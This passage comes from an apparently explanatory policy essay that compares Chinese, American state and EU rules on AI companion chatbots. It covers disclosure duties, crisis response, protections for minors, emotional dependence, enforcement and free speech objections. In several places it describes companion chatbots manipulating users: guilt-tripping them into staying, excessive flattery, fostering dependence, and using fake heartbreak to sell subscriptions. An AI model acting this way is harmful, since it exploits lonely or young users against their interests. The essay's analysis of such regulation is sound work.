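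The companies' behaviour is better evidence that the rules cover users' relationships with AI. ByteDance closed Doubao's personas but kept the general assistant, which can produce banned content just as easily. If banned content had been its only worry, it could have tightened Doubao's filters. ByteDance called the closure a product adjustment, so it isn't certain which duty, if any, led to it.

A case against an AI companion that had said nothing obscene or politically forbidden would be much clearer evidence of a move to emotional safety. Such a case would most likely come under the exit rule, because an inspector can test compliance just by trying to end a conversation.

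## How the rules compare with American and European law

New York and California had laws on companion AI in force before China did. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), seven weeks before the CAC published its draft. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul reminded AI companies of the law in an open letter. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts the two among the first few laws on companion chatbots. Park's headline still called the Chinese regulation "first-of-kind". Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, more carefully describes it as one of the first comprehensive national policies.

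Even China's ban on virtual partners for minors has an American predecessor. Washington State's HB 2225 bars chatbots from mimicking a romantic partnership with a minor, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026). Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* dates the governor's signature to 24 March 2026, 17 days before the CAC issued the final measures. But the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so China's ban came into force first.

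Some of the resemblance may be deliberate. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese AI policy specialists follow American regulation closely and often adapt ideas they find useful. The Chinese measures add three requirements that neither New York nor California had in 2025: a rule against making adults dependent, a duty to call a user's family in a crisis, and a duty to send a regulator a safety assessment of the whole service. SB 243 requires yearly reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, but they cover only crisis referrals and suicide protocols.

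### The laws side by side

American state law is changing quickly, so the table gives the position in December 2026 and marks later changes. In September 2026 California passed a second statute, SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family says ChatGPT played a role. New York added a second law on 28 October. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

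| Duty | China | California | New York | Washington and Oregon (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that simulate a lasting relationship; from January 2027, almost any chatbot unless the user is a verified adult | Companion chatbots | AI systems in general |
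| AI disclosure | Always | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Washington: always. Oregon: if the user would otherwise think it human | Unless it is obvious |
| Break reminders | Time reminder every two hours | Known minors: every three hours. From July 2027, default limits for children of one hour a session and two a day | None beyond the AI notice | Oregon: minors, every three hours. Washington: extra AI notices for minors | None |
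| Crisis response | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to a crisis line. From July 2027, more for children in imminent danger | Refer to a crisis line | Crisis protocol | None in the AI Act |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; minor mode | Limits on sexual content. From July 2027, no simulated romance | From January 2027, no simulated relationships or flattery | No manipulative engagement techniques | No harmful exploitation of age |
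| Dependence in adults | Ban on inducing it; warnings | No direct rule | No direct rule | No direct rule | Only through the bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for sensitive data | From July 2027, limits on the use of children's data | None in these laws | General privacy law | Data protection law |
| Checks before launch | Security assessment sent to the provincial CAC office | From July 2027, a child-safety risk assessment that the operator keeps | None | Public reporting on crisis protocols instead | Only for high-risk systems |
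| Enforcement | CAC and other departments: stop orders, fines up to 200,000 yuan | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day, or $25,000 per violation under the second law | Injured users can sue; Oregon sets $1,000 per violation | National authorities: up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for banned practices |

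California law covers general assistants more clearly than China's rules do. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) defines a chatbot by what it is "capable of" rather than by the service the company provides. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, which is close to the exclusion 董 and 汪 want for China.

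New York's first law has a much narrower definition. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a system counts as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks emotional questions without being prompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. This is easier to test than China's "continuous emotional interaction", but a developer could avoid the law by having its chatbot wait for the user to bring up feelings first.

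The second New York law is much broader. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies it to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. Customer service bots and work tools are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else, or if a business uses them internally.

Read literally, California's two laws leave a six-month gap in some protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and Eichen and Leong give 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. In between, an operator no longer has to give a 14-year-old break reminders and doesn't yet have to limit their sessions. The crisis protocol continues throughout. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and few large companies are likely to switch off a reminder for half a year.

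The rules also differ between US states. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warned that following California's law wouldn't be enough in those two states, which have stronger bans on manipulating minors. Adam's Law will remove much of that difference.

### Filings, lawsuits and general prohibitions

China sets out what providers must do and has officials check that they comply. A provider files a security assessment at launch, and the CAC can order changes without going to court. The American laws mostly set a few duties and allow lawsuits when a company breaches them.

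State laws differ on who can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's first law. Oregon does the reverse and gives its attorney general no enforcement role, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Washington lets injured users sue but, as LexBlog notes, sets no minimum for damages, so they have to prove what the harm cost.

American financial penalties can be much larger than Chinese ones. If a companion app ran for 30 days without a crisis protocol, New York could seek up to $450,000, about 15 times the highest fine in the Chinese measures. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one violation affecting 10,000 children could in theory cost a company $50 million. The main threat to companies in China is the stop order, which is quicker than a lawsuit but gives them less chance to argue their case first.

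Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and technical rules for larger threats. Emotional dependence doesn't fit this division well, because the individuals it harms often don't want to sue. A man who has stopped seeing his friends because he prefers his AI companion may be happy with the product. If his sister objects, she probably has no claim of her own. Lawsuits work much better for deaths and hospital admissions, because somebody knows that harm has occurred and wants to pursue it.

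One advantage of lawsuits is that plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents, some of which become public. In China, the CAC's dealings with companies mostly stay private, so outsiders learn little about which designs caused trouble. According to Just Security, a harm may go unnoticed under the American model until a family sues, while the Chinese model can push companies into blunt decisions that take companions away from users.

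The contrast is also shrinking. The text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, document what it did to reduce those risks, and publish a child safety policy. An independent auditor must check compliance by 2029 and then every two years, and the attorney general receives a summary.

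This is close to China's security assessment, but the operator keeps its risk assessment instead of filing it, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including most makers of dedicated companion apps, need no audit until 2032. In China even an app with 200 users has to file a report, which is expensive for a start-up, but the regulator at least learns that the app exists.

The EU's AI Act combines general prohibitions with duties that depend on risk. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

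A companion that talks a user into spending his rent money might meet that test, but one that only makes him reluctant to go out probably wouldn't, even if Chinese officials would be concerned about it. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, though a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is part of someone's social situation.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which Duball says applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. A company could argue that this exception covers a companion app called "AI Girlfriend", because anyone who downloads it already knows. China and New York require the notice even in such cases.

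Most text-based companions fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, whose products must meet testing and documentation requirements before they go on sale. The class includes systems that infer emotions, but only if they use biometric data such as a voice or face. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from the message "I've been crying all day" would not be. This distinction is a poor measure of emotional influence. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

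The best-known European action against a companion app came under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the app, €5 million because it lacked a valid legal basis for processing data and its age checks were inadequate. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. European regulators can therefore act against a companion app without any rule on companionship, but a company could fix both faults that led to the fine and still offer a product that made people dependent.

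### A 15-year-old with a virtual partner

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has a virtual boyfriend on an app and tells him that she intends to hurt herself.

In China the provider shouldn't have offered her the boyfriend. Even if she got in with her mother's ID number, the provider must intervene once she clearly expresses that intention, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact on file. Officials can penalise the provider if it doesn't. The measures give her family no right to compensation, so her parents would have to seek it under other laws.

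California currently allows a girl under 18 to have an AI boyfriend. If the operator knows she is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to an AI, remind her every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit material. It must also refer her to a crisis line, but SB 243 doesn't require anyone to tell her parents. If she was injured because the operator broke these rules, her family could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If the app had a proper protocol and showed her the hotline, they would need a different legal claim, such as negligence.

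From July 2027, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in her. By default, it must also stop carrying memories from one conversation to the next and stop sending her push notifications, which China's exit rule does not cover. Only a parent with a linked account can change those settings, although the law is slightly more flexible about memory from the age of 16.

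California's new crisis rule is more careful than China's. If an operator detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it does notify one. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents, but the law's text allows either option.

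That exception would protect a girl whose father beats her, whereas the Chinese text leaves the provider to find a safe way around the rule. If the operator later learns that she has seriously harmed herself, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, so her family would have evidence if they went to court.

The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid an app from offering a teenage girl an AI boyfriend, or require the app to respond to what she tells him. Article 5 would apply if the app exploited her age in a way likely to cause her significant harm, for example by telling her that he would disappear unless she stayed up with him. It would be much less likely to cover a clumsy answer to a suicidal message. Whether she could consent to the processing of her data without a parent depends on the country, because member states may set the minimum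 age for this anywhere from 13 to 16.

Her family may soon have a better chance of compensation in the EU. New product liability rules, which cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The family would still have to prove that the app was defective and caused the harm.

For this girl, California's 2027 rules look like the best of the three, as long as the operator knows her age. China's rules are stricter about the relationship and already in force, but they depend more on her family being safe to contact.

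### Should the United States regulate dependence itself?

Federal law has added little so far. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit the risks of chatbots that act as companions. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

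The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. It doesn't appear to have become law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, wrote in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states against regulating it. States have continued to act anyway, and eight of them sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

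Just Security argues that American laws are too narrow. They concentrate on children, suicide, sexual content and disclosure, and mostly leave out products designed to make adults dependent. The article calls for regulating emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, ideally under a federal law that could force design changes before harm builds up. It argues against copying China, whose politics, institutions and attitude to speech it considers too different from those of the United States.

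The article's basic argument is right. A 19-year-old isn't immune to a chatbot that makes her feel guilty for leaving, and it is strange for a law to forbid that tactic only for users under 18. The article's evidence is more mixed. It cites a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year, which shows that many people might want a companion but doesn't show that companions harm them. It also cites a study of adolescents and young adults in which nearly one in five had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7 percent of those found it helpful. People can be wrong about what helps them, but a regulator should hesitate before taking away something that nine in ten users value.

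New York comes closest to addressing dependence in adults. Its three-hour notice applies to users of all ages, and state assembly member Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the interruption was meant to disrupt the process of becoming attached. American lawmakers shared the CAC's worry but chose a very mild response.

Free speech is the most serious legal objection to going further. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech because of its content, and in 2011 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A ban on flattery would restrict what a chatbot can say, so a company would almost certainly challenge one that applied to adults. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Florida case against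 Character.AI declined to decide at an early stage that it did. Even if the company has no such right, its adult customers could claim a right to hear what they choose.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories in New York's new law are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California bans praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without that qualification, so a chatbot that calls a child's mediocre poem lovely might break New York's rule.

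The Business Council of New York State went further, predicting in a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential online tools. This is exaggerated, but the law does cover some harmless products. A chatbot can't use information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session, so a pupil who uses a general assistant for homework might have to tell it every day that they are dyslexic. It also can't imply that it has a professional relationship with the child, which is awkward for a tutoring chatbot.

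An American version of China's monitoring for dependence would also raise a privacy problem, because it would create intimate records that the police or a spouse's divorce lawyer might later try to obtain. New York's timer avoids this problem because it works the same way for every user, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a dependent user from someone writing a long story.

Age verification affects adults even when a law is only about children. From January, New York operators must check that a user is an adult before offering features such as a simulated relationship, and the user's own statement isn't enough. A man who hasn't told anyone he is gay, for example, will have to go through this check before he can talk privately to an AI boyfriend. The law reduces the privacy risk by requiring companies to offer a method that doesn't rely on government ID and to delete the age data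 afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

California's method is less intrusive because the chatbot company never needs to see an ID card. Eichen and Leong explain that the phone's operating system will collect the user's age when someone sets up the account, then pass apps an age bracket such as 13 to 15. But a child using a parent's old phone may appear to be an adult. Zhou Qi exploited much the same weakness in China by using her relatives' ID numbers. Operators who prefer not to check ages can give every user the children's protections.

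IAPP's *A view from DC* says that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". A law on adult dependence would do better to regulate sales tactics. California has already written suitable rules for children, which bar a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or asking for gifts and purchases as if the relationship depended on them. If these rules applied to everyone, they would require no age checks or estimates of how dependent a user is, and an inspector could test compliance with an ordinary account. They would still face a free speech challenge, but a state has a much stronger case for banning the use of fake heartbreak to sell subscriptions than for banning chatbots from being too nice.
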